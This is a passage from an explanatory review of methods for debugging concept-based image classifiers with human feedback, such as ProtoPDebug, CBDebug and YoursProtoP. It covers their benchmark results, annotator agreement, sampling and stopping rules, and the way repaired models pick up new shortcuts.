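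| Method | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc model, birds | Post-hoc model, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | not applicable | not applicable |
| CBDebug without added pictures | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
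| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved on the original model in all four cases, but the results varied a lot between sessions. For the post-hoc model on birds, CBDebug did slightly worse than the version without added pictures, but the standard deviation was 16 points, so this is little evidence of a real difference. ProtoPDebug did not improve the model here, although it had done well in its own tests, which used fewer prototypes and specially selected species.

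Some of the gain might have been possible without human feedback. Learning from Failure, an existing method that infers which examples are misleading from how a network trains, raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy to 75.4% on birds and 56.0% on cats and dogs. CBDebug scored 4.0 and 1.3 points higher, respectively, but both differences were within one standard deviation of CBDebug's results.

The two students who judged each PIP-Net model agreed on 98% of the bird prototypes and 82% of those for cats and dogs. For text concepts, agreement was only 51% and 45%. Enouen and Galhotra note that retraining still helped, so the method may tolerate some disagreement about which concepts to remove.

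They also replaced the students with GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, which judged text concepts from their names. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task was to tell blonde from dark hair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Such feedback costs almost nothing, but a language model given only the name "red light" cannot detect that the unit also responds to pedestrians.

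### When the unwanted concept is partly right

These methods work best for concepts the model should not use at all, such as a watermark. The faulty "red light" unit is different because it mixes two concepts that the car needs.

If the supervisor forbids the mixed unit, the similarity penalty also penalizes the correct units that should replace it. Suppose all four combinations of lights and pedestrians are equally common and every object takes up the same area of the image. Correct "pedestrian" and "red light" units then each have a similarity of about 0.71 to the mixed unit, even when κ compares locations, because the mixed unit also highlights every pedestrian and every red light. With weights of 2 each, the two correct units together get a penalty of 5.7, while a copy of the mixed unit gets 4.

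CBDebug's weights would not help either. The mixed unit is on in every "stop" frame and off in every "go" frame, so there are no exceptions to emphasise. CBDebug also pastes examples of a removed concept into other images without changing their labels. This is reasonable for a water background, but for the mixed unit it could put a pedestrian into a frame labelled "go" and teach the car to drive at people.

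When a unit responds to two different things, the better correction is to split it. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues present YoursProtoP, which adapts and splits prototypes according to a user's feedback. They tested it on artificial birds and in a user study with photographs of birds, cars and pets, and report more consistent concepts without a loss of accuracy. But the user has to notice that a unit responds to two things before requesting a split.

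### Choosing which decisions to inspect

Supervisors who review only wrong predictions will never find a fault like the one in the car. A random sample would also include correct decisions, but it can easily miss rare scenes. People also have little reason to check the concepts behind a correct decision.

The model can also choose which decisions a person reviews, usually those it is least certain about, but this leaves out its confident errors. If the car selects only foggy frames, the supervisor will see its answers improve from round to round and may conclude that the car is almost ready. Bontempelli and colleagues mention an alternative in which a person chooses the decisions, possibly with the machine's help, and attribute it to Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020).

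ProtoPDebug and CBDebug largely avoid this choice by having people inspect every concept. But they show visual concepts through the patches that activate them most. If the mixed unit responds to red lights with 0.97 and to pedestrians with 0.90, its top ten examples may all be red lights. Ten random images in which the unit is on would be more informative. If one in five images that activate the unit contained a pedestrian but no red light, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 11% of the time.

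No study described here compares these ways of choosing on concept errors that leave the prediction correct. A comparison would need models with known concept errors, supervisors who don't know where the errors are, and equal inspection time for each approach.

### When to stop

ProtoPDebug stops when people no longer find anything wrong. In the bird study, a prototype passed if participants did not flag the one image that activated it most. The framework of Bontempelli and colleagues lets the supervisor stop once the model looks good enough. Neither rule estimates how many faults remain.

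A random sample can provide an upper limit on how often a model's decisions involve wrong concepts. If a supervisor who would notice every wrong concept finds none in 300 randomly chosen decisions, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of decisions have one. If the supervisor notices only a third of the errors, roughly the share of wrong values that participants changed in Bogani and colleagues' bird task, the limit rises to 3%. The most activated images can't provide such a limit because they are not a random sample. Even a limit of 1% may be too high if the remaining errors all involve pedestrians.

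Each test must also use a new sample. If the developer keeps retraining the model until it passes on the same 300 images, passing is weak evidence that it would pass on others.

### Checking that a repair has not created a new shortcut

Removing one shortcut often leads a model to learn another. In the ProtoPDebug bird study, the network started using the sea to identify one species after the first round of corrections. In the CBDebug experiments, after users removed background concepts such as "beach" and "forest" from the post-hoc model, ordinary retraining replaced them with "water" and "bamboo".

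A retrained model can be more accurate and still rely on irrelevant concepts. After CBDebug's retraining on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose sharply, but the five most important concepts for dark hair were "dark color", "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house", at least three of which have nothing to do with hair. Worst-group accuracy only measures whether the model still relies on the coincidence that defines the groups, in this case gender, so it may not reveal a new coincidence that nobody has used to divide the data.

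The safest check is to inspect every concept after each round, since retraining can change any of them. This was easy for ten prototypes. The full bird data set has 200 species, so with two prototypes per species, five images per prototype and six seconds per image, a round would take each participant more than three hours. Inspecting only the concepts whose activations have changed most would be faster but could miss a gradual change over several rounds.

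### Keeping corrections through later training

Developers often retrain a model on new data or replace its image network. Whether old feedback is still valid afterward depends on its form. Feedback such as "remove unit 17" is useless if unit 17 now detects something else. Text concepts keep their names, but a new vision-language model may respond differently to the same name.

Image patches last longer because people can still recognise them. But the new network converts them into its own internal vectors, so two patches that were close in the old network may be far apart in the new one. A penalty that used to prevent a whole type of background might then prevent only the exact examples in the forbidden set. The ProtoPDebug experiments kept the underlying image network fixed, so they did not test this.

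Rules such as "never focus on colour" are the easiest corrections to carry over to a new model, provided that the model represents colour correctly. But they can become outdated. If a city starts marking crossings with a colour, a model that must ignore colour will miss them. Developers would need to record the reason for each correction so they can decide when it no longer applies.

### Faults that no single explanation shows

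All these methods collect feedback on individual decisions or concepts, but Bontempelli and colleagues point out that some faults, such as leakage, do not appear in explanations of individual decisions. If the "red light" score is slightly higher when a pedestrian is present, it still looks correct in every frame, so a supervisor who sees one frame at a time finds no error to mark.

A bias in the error rate is just as hard to see. A unit might miss 2% of pedestrians by day and 6% at night, but each miss looks like an ordinary mistake, and the difference would show up only in a count over many labelled frames. Even then, it isn't obvious how to turn the correction "too many pedestrians are missed at night" into a penalty on particular weights or patches.

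Other faults have causes that feedback cannot correct, such as a network that is too small or training that failed to converge. If a concept stays wrong after several rounds of correction, its explanations do not show whether the model needs more feedback or a different architecture.
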